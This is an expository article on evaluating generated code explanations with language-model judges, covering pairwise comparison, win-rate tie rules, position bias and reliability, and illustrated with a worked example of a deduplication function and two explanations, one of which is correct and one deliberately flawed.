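# Grading generated code explanations with a language-model judge: pairwise win rates, position bias and reliability

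## What a code explanation is and why language models are asked to grade it

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does, how it works or why its author wrote it that way. Programmers write explanations for colleagues, teachers write them for students, and large language models now write them on request and in any number. Choosing between these models, or improving one, requires a way to tell which explanations are better. Reading them all is slow, so researchers often have another language model, the LLM judge, grade them. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two explanations of the same code and picks the better one or declares a tie. Researchers combine these verdicts over many pieces of code into win rates, which they use to rank the explainers, the models or methods that wrote the explanations.

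A one-line Python function makes the task concrete:

```python
def f(xs): return [x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[:i]]
```

The function keeps an element of the list `xs` only if its value does not occur earlier in the list. Given `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, it returns `[3, 1, 2]`. Suppose two explainers describe it as follows.

> **Explanation A.** Returns the values in `xs` without repeats, keeping the first occurrence of each in the original order.

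> **Explanation B.** This function removes duplicates from a list in a single, elegant expression. It uses `enumerate` to pair each element with its position, then compares the element with a slice of the list to decide whether to keep it. When a value appears more than once, the function keeps its last occurrence. It makes only one pass over the list, so it runs in linear time and scales well to large inputs.

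Explanation A is correct. Explanation B reads well but makes two errors. The function does not keep last occurrences, which would turn `[3, 1, 3, 2]` into `[1, 3, 2]`. The claim about speed is also wrong, because of the slice. For the element at position i, Python copies the i elements before it and searches the copy. A list of n elements therefore takes 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 copying steps, close to 50 million for a list of 10,000. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work, so the running time is quadratic. The outer loop does make "one pass", so this error is easy to miss.

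### Summaries, comments and feedback

A code explanation is close to a code summary, which is a short description of what code does that leaves out the steps. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) lists both among the tasks that turn code into natural language, and identifies succinctness as the distinguishing feature of a summary. Most of the research on grading concerns summaries, so much of what we know about grading explanations comes from studies of summaries.

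A comment is text in the source file next to the code. *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses "comment" and "summary" as synonyms and sorts them by what they describe: what the code does, why it exists, how to use it, how it works, or what properties it has. By that sorting, A is a "what" text, and B mixes "what", "how it is done" and a property, the running time. Source files also contain comments that don't explain the code, such as copyright notices and reminders of unfinished work.

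Unlike an explanation, which describes the code as it stands, feedback on a student's program is addressed to the person who wrote it and has to identify what is wrong. The two can overlap in practice. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models* (Sarsa, Denny and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a line-by-line explanation of a student's own faulty program could help the student find the fault.

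### The qualities of an explanation

A grader can look for at least five things in an explanation, and the two explanations of `f` divide them unevenly.

| Quality | What the grader asks | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth to the code | Is every statement correct? | Yes | No, two are false |
| Completeness | Does it cover what the reader needs to know? | The result only | Result, method and cost, two of them wrongly |
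| Clarity | Can the reader follow it? | Yes | Yes |
| Conciseness | Does every word earn its place? | 17 words | 84 words |
| Fit to the reader | Does it suit this reader's knowledge and purpose? | Suits a programmer who wants to call `f` | Would suit a beginner, if it were true |

These qualities conflict with each other. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), a framework for scoring code summaries, rates four of them from 0 to 1: correctness, conciseness, fluency and abstraction, meaning the absence of low-level implementation detail. Summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.88 for correctness but only 0.42 for conciseness. The model tended to list the code's steps one by one, which described the behaviour accurately but made the summaries longer. CodeT5, a much smaller model, scored 0.90 for conciseness, but its brevity made its summaries less correct. None of the eleven models came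 first on all four scales.

How well an explanation suits its reader is the hardest quality to define in advance, because it depends on who the reader is. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that a first-year student needs the basic concepts while an advanced one can use technical depth, and that someone learning syntax needs a different explanation from someone looking for a bug. Language models now use explanations too. Dristi and Dwyer gave code summaries to models that had to translate the code or make it faster. The models' success correlated with the correctness of the summary (0.41 for translation, 0.59 for optimisation), while conciseness and fluency hardly mattered.

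Graders can disagree even about a single quality. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of program failures, the human raters were never unanimous about brevity. An instruction that only asks for the "better" explanation leaves the grader, human or model, to decide how much each quality matters. For `f`, the choice is easy for a grader who puts accuracy first, but one who puts completeness or polish first will choose B.

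### Why word overlap fails

For years researchers avoided the problem of weighting by comparing each generated text with a reference, usually the original developer's comment. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, computes the share of short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and like BLEU it does not take the code as input.

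*Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why comparing a generated text with a reference works badly for code. The reference may be poor or out of date, because developers do not always revise a comment when they revise the code. A good text may also say the same thing as the reference in other words. Translation researchers reduce the second problem by collecting several valid translations of each sentence and having people check them, but a function taken from a software repository usually comes with a single comment that nobody has checked.

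Both faults show up with `f`. Suppose the developer's comment is "Removes duplicates from a list." It is true, but it omits which occurrence survives, the one fact on which A and B disagree. Explanation A shares no word with the comment and scores zero on both metrics. Explanation B, which is false, contains the whole comment word for word, so it gets the maximum score for recall, the share of the reference that the text reproduces. Its BLEU score is only about 0.04, because most of its 84 words have no match in the comment, but that is still higher than A's.

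Mastropaolo and colleagues review two studies that tested metrics for code summaries against human readers. In an experiment by Stapleton and colleagues, 45 students and professional developers worked with summarised functions, and the BLEU and ROUGE scores of the generated summaries did not correlate with how well the participants understood the code. A survey by Roy and colleagues, with more than 6,000 ratings, found that a gap of less than two points on such metrics does not indicate a meaningful difference in quality, and that BLEU is unreliable even for larger gaps.

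One alternative was to compare meanings instead of words. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) recommends using a language model to turn the generated summary and the reference comment into numerical vectors, then measuring the angle between them. This method tracked human ratings of similarity better than sentence-level BLEU. It gives credit for synonyms, but a summary that closely matches a bad reference comment still gets a high score. Mastropaolo and colleagues trained a metric, SIDE, to measure how well a summary matches the code itself.

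Language models made the mismatch worse because, as Sun and colleagues note, their summaries use different wording from developers' comments and tend to give more detail. In *Agent4cs* (2026), summaries written with GPT-4o scored 0.189 on ROUGE-L, although human raters and LLM judges both gave them high marks. Even so, 22 of the 29 studies that Farjana and colleagues reviewed report at least one overlap metric.

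### Human graders

The obvious alternative is to have people read the explanations. Sarsa and colleagues did this in 2022 with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. They had Codex write five step-by-step explanations of each solution to four beginners' exercises. Four researchers then checked the 20 explanations together, line by line. They applied a strict standard, marking a line wrong if it said "less than or equal to" where the code tested "less than", or if it described an `elif` branch without "otherwise" or a similar word.

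Ninety per cent of the explanations covered every part of the program, but only 117 of their 174 lines (67.2%) were correct. Many of the errors reversed a comparison, so that `speed > 100` became "if speed is less than 100". The errors were also concentrated in certain programs, and the five explanations of a currency converter had none. Codex's explanations in 2022 were nearly always complete but often wrong, and a single overall rating would have obscured that difference. Counting correct lines suits only explanations that go step by step. Counting correct sentences instead would give B two out of four and A one out of one, with no credit to B for attempting more.

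In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues (2023) asked students, the intended readers, to rate code explanations. Students in a first-year course at the University of Auckland first explained three short C functions. The researchers mixed 27 of these explanations with 27 by OpenAI's GPT-3, and 954 students each rated four from the pool on five-point scales. GPT-3's explanations scored higher for ease of understanding (4.12 against 3.75) and accuracy (4.0 against 3.78), with no significant difference in length. Across all pairings of a GPT-3 explanation with a student's, GPT-3's was rated easier to understand in about 60% and more accurate in about 56%, a lead the researchers class as weak.

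Those accuracy figures record what first-year students believed, and they could be wrong. For a function that finds the largest value in an array, the lowest-rated GPT-3 text was the single sentence "This code snippet returns the largest value in an array of integers." Although it is entirely correct, students gave it 3.7 for accuracy, against 4.5 for a longer GPT-3 text that walked through the loop. They seem to have marked it down for being short, and many wrote that they wanted inputs, outputs and line-by-line detail. Educators who set "explain in plain English" questions, however, have usually ranked a brief statement of purpose above a line-by-line paraphrase, because it shows that the student has understood the code as a whole. Explanation A might therefore do well with an instructor and badly with a class.

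### Language models as judges

These two studies graded only 20 and 54 explanations. Ranking ten explainers on 200 functions involves 9,000 pairs of texts, because there are 45 pairings of explainers for each function, and every reader has to know how to program. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly because it is expensive, takes time and requires specialist knowledge. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes LLM judges as suited to tasks where metrics capture only part of the quality and a large study with people would cost too much.

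He and colleagues define a language-model judge as a function that takes a type of evaluation, a set of criteria, the text or texts to assess and, optionally, a reference. It returns a result and may add its reasons and suggestions for improvement. Because the reference is optional, the judge can assess an explanation against the code alone, without the developer's comment.

The type of evaluation matters most here. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one explanation and gives it a score. With a prompt printed in *ReFEree* (2026), for instance, the judge reads the code and a summary and outputs only a number from 1 to 5, based on whether the summary is consistent with the code and adds nothing unrelated. The judge would score explanations A and B in separate calls. In a pairwise comparison, it would see `f`, A and B together and choose between the two explanations. In listwise evaluation,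 the judge orders three or more texts at once. Not all papers use these terms this way. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) calls its method pairwise, but its judge checks how far a summary agrees with one fixed summary of the same code and lists omissions and contradictions, without choosing a winner.

The MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues popularised the use of language models as judges in general chat, and the practice spread quickly to software engineering. A count by He and colleagues found one software engineering study that used a language-model judge in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in the first eight months of 2025. The judges graded generated code in 27 of these 42 studies and code summaries in eight. Sun and colleagues compared automatic methods of scoring summaries and found that GPT-4's scores agreed best with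 human ratings. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo was the best of the judges they tested but still often misjudged both code and summaries.

OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o were the usual graders from 2023 to 2025, and "GPT-4-class" is shorthand for a judge of about their ability. Newer models have overtaken them, but researchers still use the older ones as graders. In a review of 134 healthcare studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), GPT-4o was the most common single judge, used in 34 studies. *EJAI* (2026), a November paper on civic documents, had GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-6 Astra look for unsupported claims. GPT-4o flagged 7 of 185 claims (4%) and Astra flagged 25 (14%), while the human raters' figure was 9%. Changing the judge can therefore change what counts as an error, so results from one generation of judges can't be assumed to hold for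 the next.

At the end of 2026, researchers use judges from several companies and often use more than one. Dristi and Dwyer tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as scorers of code summaries, as a baseline for their own method, which rebuilds the code from the summary. Outside code, *ComplexIF* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, a model with downloadable weights, and *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares judges that include Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions use memory, had GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 judge the same 400 pairs of texts. Both preferred the same method overall, but GPT-6 Pro could not tell the texts apart in 42% of the pairs, compared with 21% for Fable 5.1.

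## How a pairwise comparison is run

A pairwise evaluation starts with a sample of code, which has to be checked. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took functions and their developers' summaries from CodeXGLUE, a public dataset. Many of the summaries were wrong, so the researchers selected again and checked every item by hand. Very easy code is also a poor choice, because a comparison is uninformative if all the explainers describe the function equally well. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks for general chat, Anand (2026) kept the questions on which the systems' scores differed most. Differences between systems then accounted for 16.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 4 to 5% on two public question sets and 19.2% on a third. However, functions that pass this kind of screening no longer represent ordinary code, so the win rate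 will exaggerate the difference a user would notice.

Each explainer then writes one explanation per function under the same instructions, which should specify the intended reader and the approximate length. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* warns that judges often report false disagreements between two summaries when one is simply more detailed. Chance also affects the result, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared models on general chat questions, first with independent random numbers and then with the same random numbers for every model. This changed the win rates and even the ranking. Generating several explanations per function is safer where the budget allows.

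### The judge's prompt

For the function `f` and its two explanations, a short prompt could look like this:

```
Compare two explanations of the same Python function.

READER
A programmer who knows Python and is deciding whether to call the function.

The judge compares the two explanations on three criteria, in order of importance. The first is whether every statement about the code is true. The second is whether the reader learns what the function returns and what might surprise a caller. The third is whether the text is clear and no longer than it needs to be.

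CODE
def f(xs): return [x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[:i]]

EXPLANATION 1
Returns the values in xs without repeats, keeping the first occurrence
of each in the original order.

EXPLANATION 2
(the full text of explanation B)

The judge is instructed to work out independently what the code does, then check each explanation against the code and list any false statements. It should answer TIE only if neither explanation is better by these criteria.

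End with one line: VERDICT: 1, VERDICT: 2 or VERDICT: TIE
```

The judge can check each statement against the code. Without the code, B's claim that the function keeps the last occurrence would seem as plausible as A's claim that it keeps the first.

The line about the reader helps the judge decide how much detail is enough. Some researchers also give the judge a role. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes CODERPE, a method in which the judge assesses a summary in the role of a code reviewer, the code's author or a system analyst.

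The criteria need an order of importance because they conflict. The baseline prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives no criteria, only the task and the two responses. The default prompt for general chat in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) names six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. That list suits code explanations badly because accuracy is only one of the six, and explanation B offers more depth and detail than A.

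The labels "1" and "2" hide who wrote each text. But even a neutral label can sway a judge. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the answer labelled "Assistant A".

The option to declare a tie matters because two explanations can be equally good, and the wording of that option affects how often the judge uses it. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only if the responses are "truly indistinguishable", a standard that few pairs of explanations would meet.

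The model prompt omits two common additions: an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, and a set of graded examples. Zheng and colleagues included the instruction, which does no harm but did not remove position bias or length bias. Adding three graded examples raised GPT-4's position consistency, the share of pairs for which it prefers the same text after the answers are swapped, from 65.0% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. They cautioned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

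### Reasoning, parsing and recording

A language model writes from left to right, so its written reasoning can influence its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. Some methods skip the reasoning to save money. When Wang and colleagues ran G-Eval, they had the judge give its verdict immediately, stopped it after 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and repeated the call 20 times. They scored each verdict as 1, −1 or 0 and declared a tie if the average was between −0.7 and 0.7.

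Asking the judge to solve the problem first can prevent serious mistakes. In a small test with mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt of Zheng and colleagues, but in only 6 when the prompt told it to work out the solution before grading. For `f`, the judge would trace a short list through the code, which exposes B's first error. Newer "thinking" models reason at length before they answer. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 26 judges chose between correct and incorrect code. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 82.1% of the time on average, while the judges without such reasoning all scored below 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

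A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. Wang and colleagues searched for fixed patterns and counted a reply without a valid verdict as a draw. Counting these replies as draws pulls the win rate towards 50% when a judge often breaks the format, so it is better to repeat the call and report how many replies remain unusable. Sometimes the format itself causes the errors. The prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) asked for a rating of each answer inside braces, but the locally run models often left out the braces, so the researchers removed them from the format.

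Other failures are harder to see. Some of Anand's reasoning judges returned empty replies because the token limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. Anand also repeated calls to measure how much a judge varies, but for 99.8% of the repeats the service returned a stored copy of the first reply. This made the judges look perfectly consistent, and the error was visible only in the identifiers attached to the replies.

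The judge sees every pair of explanations a second time in the opposite order, because order alone can change the verdict. Anand found that only 15.9% of papers comparing systems with an LLM judge controlled for order. The record of each call should contain the two explanations and their order, the prompt, the exact version of the judge, its full reply and the extracted verdict.

### From verdicts to a win rate

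The win rate of explainer A against explainer B is

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

where one comparison is one function, judged in both orders. Suppose the judge compares A and B on 200 functions and never declares a tie itself.

| What the judge preferred | Functions | A's result |
|---|---|---|
| A in both orders | 90 | Win |
| B in both orders | 50 | Loss |
| Whichever text came first | 48 | Inconsistent |
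| Whichever text came second | 12 | Inconsistent |

Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and treat inconsistent results as ties. By that rule A has 90 wins and 60 ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of (90 + 30) / 200 = 60%. Dropping the 60 inconsistent pairs instead gives 90 / 140, or 64.3%, from the same verdicts. This 4.3-point difference is more than half the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, so a win rate means little without a stated tie rule.

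A third method, averaging all 400 verdicts, also gives 60% here because A wins exactly one of the two verdicts on every inconsistent pair. But if the judge prefers A in one order and declares a tie in the other, averaging gives A three quarters of a point for that function, while the rule of Zheng and colleagues gives it half a point.

Dropping inconsistent pairs also hides how many there were. An explainer with 9 wins, 5 losses and 186 inconsistent pairs would get the same 64.3%, even though the judge consistently preferred one text for only 14 functions. Publishing the four counts avoids this and lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

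### Pairwise or pointwise

Pairwise comparison takes many judge calls. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for running LLM judges, compares every pair of outputs and ranks them by win rate. For ten explainers and 200 functions, judging every pair in both orders takes 18,000 calls, while pointwise scoring, which rates each explanation on its own, takes 2,000. Comparing each explainer with one fixed baseline, as Anand did, would take 4,000.

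CodeJudgeBench provides the most direct evidence on the benefit of the extra calls, though it covers generated code rather than explanations. Jiang and colleagues assembled 5,352 pairs of programs, program repairs and unit tests, each with one correct and one incorrect member. The judge could not run the code. The researchers prompted it to write its own answer before choosing, allowed no ties, and averaged its accuracy over both orders of each pair. On the program-writing task, they also had ten judges score each program separately from 1 to 5.

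The separate scores were often too coarse to tell the correct program from the incorrect one, with ties in 37 to 60% of pairs, depending on the judge. QwQ-32B, an openly available thinking model, scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs and the incorrect one higher in only 7.3%. Breaking its ties at random would give it an accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 76.9% in the benchmark's main pairwise test. Pointwise scoring therefore made this judge somewhat less accurate, mostly because it often gave both programs the same score.

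Ties of this kind should be common with explanations too, since two competent explanations can easily both earn a 4. The accuracy figures do not apply to explanations, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while an explanation can be partly true and can suit one reader better than another.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much of each response the judge should see. Across twelve judges, average accuracy was 69.3% when they saw the code without comments, 70.3% with comments and 71.4% with the whole response, including the text around the code. They recommend showing the whole response, but the differences are small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with code and comments (82.0%) and worst with the whole response (80.6%). The result suggests that prose about code can help a judge assess the code, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell whether the prose is true, which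 is the task when grading explanations.

Evidence from outside code also favours pairwise comparison. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), which tested judges at picking the best of several responses, the pairwise method did best for most combinations of benchmark and judge. Anand measured reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects stable differences between systems. Different judges favour different systems, so one judge's reliability has a ceiling even with unlimited questions:

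ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

The second variance measures how much the judges differ in which systems they favour. In the pairwise test, the two variances were 0.0801 and 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986. Pointwise scores from 0 to 5 gave ceilings between 0.60 and 0.79 with a panel that included weak and outdated judges, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with current judges. The advantage of pairwise comparison is therefore smaller with current judges, and the pairwise figure comes from only 11 systems. High reliability also doesn't show that the judges are correct, because judges that all prefer polished writing will agree with each other.

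The main objection to the pairwise method is that placing two texts side by side makes small differences visible, including those that should not count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in pairs of chat answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of the pairwise comparisons, but it overtook its rival in only 9% of cases when the two were scored separately. In another test, the two answers followed their instructions equally well. The four judges, open models from the Llama and Qwen families, returned a tie in 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons, whereas their separate scores were equal in 85 to 93% of cases.

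Wang and colleagues recommend scoring outputs separately rather than comparing them in pairs. In their test on code summaries, GPT-4o picked the right outcome for only 25.0% of pairs, below the 33.3% expected from guessing between a win, a loss and a tie. But they derived the correct outcomes from scores that human raters had given each summary separately, not from side-by-side comparisons, and counted a difference of less than half a point as a tie. About a third of the pairs were ties, and a judge that picked a winner in any of them was marked wrong. GPT-4o's separate scores for summaries also matched the human scores poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. Support for the recommendation therefore comes mainly from the study's other two tasks, translating and generating code.

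Pairwise comparison and scoring each text separately often give the same result about which text is better. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade first-turn chat answers both ways, the results matched in 97% of cases where neither method gave a tie, but in only 70% when ties counted. Pairwise comparison is more likely to find a difference between explanations of similar quality. Checking each explanation separately for false statements can guard against a verdict based on style.

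### One verdict or several criteria

The model prompt asks for one overall verdict, but a judge can also give a verdict on each criterion. In *PublicAgent* (2025), a system that writes reports from public data, the judge names a winner for each of four criteria and an overall winner. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, which gives a separate win rate for each criterion. For `f`, separate verdicts would show that A wins on truth even if B wins on completeness.

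Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested whether judging by separate criteria brings a model's verdicts closer to human preferences. They used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to judge 3,785 pairs of generated programs on which people had voted. The judge first wrote criteria for the task. In one version, it then checked each program separately against the criteria. In another, it compared the two programs on each criterion and could also answer "tie" or "insufficient" evidence.

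| Method | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 60.4% |
| Criteria, each program checked separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, programs compared on each | 61.8% |
| One overall verdict, with guidance on human preferences | 64.4% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

Checking each program separately against criteria did worse than asking for a single overall verdict, and comparing the programs directly on each criterion did only slightly better. Adding guidance that describes where the judge's preferences differed from people's, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated from a separate fifth of the data, helped more. The full method combines this guidance with pairwise criteria, splits tied criteria into finer ones and discards any criterion verdict that changes when the programs swap places. Without the guidance, this method reached 62.2%.

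Criteria can also introduce errors. In one example, one criterion was whether the user could change the program's settings while it ran. Neither program allowed this, but the judge still awarded the criterion to one of them.

The same approach could work for explanations, but the guidance would have to come from people's votes on explanations, because what they value in a program is a poor guide to what they want to read. If the verdicts on truth, clarity and completeness count equally, a false explanation can win two to one. Li and colleagues had the judge weigh the criteria in a final step, partly because a large difference in correctness can outweigh several small advantages in style.

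### Reference answers and panels

The judge can check both texts against a reference answer. In the mathematics test, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20 cases when the prompt included a solution it had written in a separate call, compared with 6 when it solved the problem and graded in the same call. Zheng and colleagues noticed that in the single call it often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. For explanations, the judge could write its own description of the code in a separate call, before it sees either text. A developer's comment is a riskier reference, as the faulty summaries in CodeXGLUE show. For a short function like `f`, the output of a few test runs is a safer reference than the judge's description or a developer's comment.

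A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. The number of judges needed depends on the method. In Anand's tests with 30 questions from MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, pointwise scoring required five current judges to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold. In the pairwise test, one judge was enough. With the larger pool of judges, switching from a plain rubric to MT-Bench's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and reference answers cut the number required from 18 to 3. Because all three changes were made at once, the reduction can't be attributed to the reference answers alone.

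Panel members from the same model family add less than their number suggests. Anand found that open models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family. A second judge is still useful in a pairwise study because it shows whether the winner depends on the choice of judge. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges in software engineering, concludes from earlier studies that the judges' decisions are sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt. If two judges rank the explainers differently, both rankings belong in the results.

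## Position bias: how the order of the two explanations changes the verdict

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an explanation because of where it appears in the prompt. In the example of 200 functions, the judge's verdict changed on 60 when the explanations were swapped. It chose whichever explanation came first on 48 of these and whichever came second on 12. A researcher who showed the judge each pair only once would miss these contradictions, and the win rate would depend on the order used.

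### Three measures of order effects

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measure three things that a single win rate mixes together. Repetition stability is how often the judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same text after the two are swapped. Preference direction shows whether an inconsistent judge tends to favour the first text or the second.

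The 200-function example has no repeated prompts, so it gives no figure for stability. The other figures follow from its four counts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate if A always comes first | (90 + 48) / 200 | 69% |
| A's win rate if A always comes second | (90 + 12) / 200 | 51% |
| Position consistency | (90 + 50) / 200 | 70% |
| Share of all verdicts that the first-shown text wins | (140 + 2 × 48) / 400 | 59% |
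| Direction, on the scale of Shi and colleagues | (12 − 48) / 200 | −0.18 |

On each of the 140 consistent functions, the first-shown text wins exactly one of the two verdicts, so these functions account for the 140 in the fourth row. The direction score runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first text to 1 for a judge that always picks the second. For pairs, the longer formula that Shi and colleagues use to define the score reduces to this subtraction.

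A judge's verdicts can depend on order without favoring either position overall. If the 60 inconsistent functions had split 30 to 30, consistency would still be 70%, but the first-shown text would win exactly half of all verdicts. A study that reported only the direction would show no bias, even though order decided the verdict on 30% of the functions.

Stability matters because chance alone can make a judge inconsistent. A judge that departs from its usual verdict in 10% of calls will contradict itself on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs even if order has no effect. But chance would split those contradictions about evenly between the two positions. With 60 contradictions, the expected count for the first position is 30 and the standard deviation is 3.9, so a count of 48 almost certainly reflects a real preference for that position.

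Studies do not always separate random noise from order effects. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. But the study also randomized the order of the answers in each trial, so this figure may include order effects as well as noise.

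### The study by Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on MT-Bench and DevBench. On MT-Bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 chat models with those of a fixed baseline model, on 80 questions. On DevBench, each judge compared software design documents, such as class diagrams and architecture plans, with a baseline document by a human author. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave 7,040 verdicts. Their paper reports a total of more than 150,000 verdicts in the abstract and more than 100,000 in the body. Neither set contains code explanations, but the design documents are closer because they also describe software.

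To measure stability, the researchers repeated a subset of the prompts three times, with the judges' random variation left on. Three repeats give a coarse scale, so a judge that tossed a coin between two verdicts would still average 0.75. The table shows six of the 15 judges, plus Llama 4 Scout from a later test of seven more open models. A positive direction means the judge favoured the second text.

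| Judge | Stability, chat | Consistency, chat | Direction, chat | Consistency, design | Direction, design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
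| Llama 4 Scout | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Random variation between calls explains only part of the inconsistency. GPT-4 departed from its usual verdict in about 3% of calls on chat answers. That rate would make roughly 6% of swapped pairs inconsistent, but the actual figure was 18%. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 24% of pairs.

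The bias also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position preference on chat answers but clearly favoured the second design document. Llama 4 Scout was about as consistent as GPT-4o on chat answers, but on design documents it favoured the second text in 88% of pairs. A judge's consistency on general chat is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on code explanations, so researchers should measure it on the explanations themselves.

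Judges were less consistent when they compared more texts at once. When four of the judges had to choose the best of three chat answers instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some of the drop is expected, because a consistent judge now has to pick the same winner in three orders instead of two.

### Why close explainers suffer most

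Using regression, Shi and colleagues found that the judge, the task and the difference in quality between the two texts all predicted consistency, while the length of the texts hardly did. Judges were most consistent when one text was much better and least consistent when the two were similar in quality.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Shi and colleagues inferred quality from the same verdicts they used to measure consistency. They defined the quality gap as the distance between a candidate's win rate and 50%, counting inconsistent pairs as ties. By that definition, a candidate with a win rate of 90% must have beaten the baseline consistently on at least 80% of the questions, so some of the high consistency at large gaps is guaranteed. The definition guarantees no such minimum near 50%, so the low consistency there is a real finding. Shi and colleagues also cite an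 earlier study by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, which measured the gap from scores and also found more conflicting verdicts when the scores were close.

Order has the most influence when it is hard to tell which of two explainers is better, which is usually why researchers run a pairwise comparison. Suppose two explainers are nearly equal, and the judge prefers A in both orders on 42 functions, B in both orders on 38, whichever text comes first on 96, and whichever comes second on 24. If A always comes first, it wins (42 + 96) / 200 = 69% of the comparisons. If A always comes second, it wins (42 + 24) / 200 = 33%. A researcher who used only one order would report a clear winner, but which explainer won would depend on the order. The average of the two orders is 51%.

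On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict. The contested pairs tended to have small quality gaps, and most judges showed position bias on them. As explainers improve, more of their explanations will be close in quality, which could offset some of the gain from better judges.

### Judges in 2026

The judges in the main test by Shi and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024. Among newer judges, position bias varies widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. They measured position bias as the difference between the first-shown text's share of wins and one half, which would be 0.09 in the 200-function example. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.083, almost twice the 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is nearly two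 years older.

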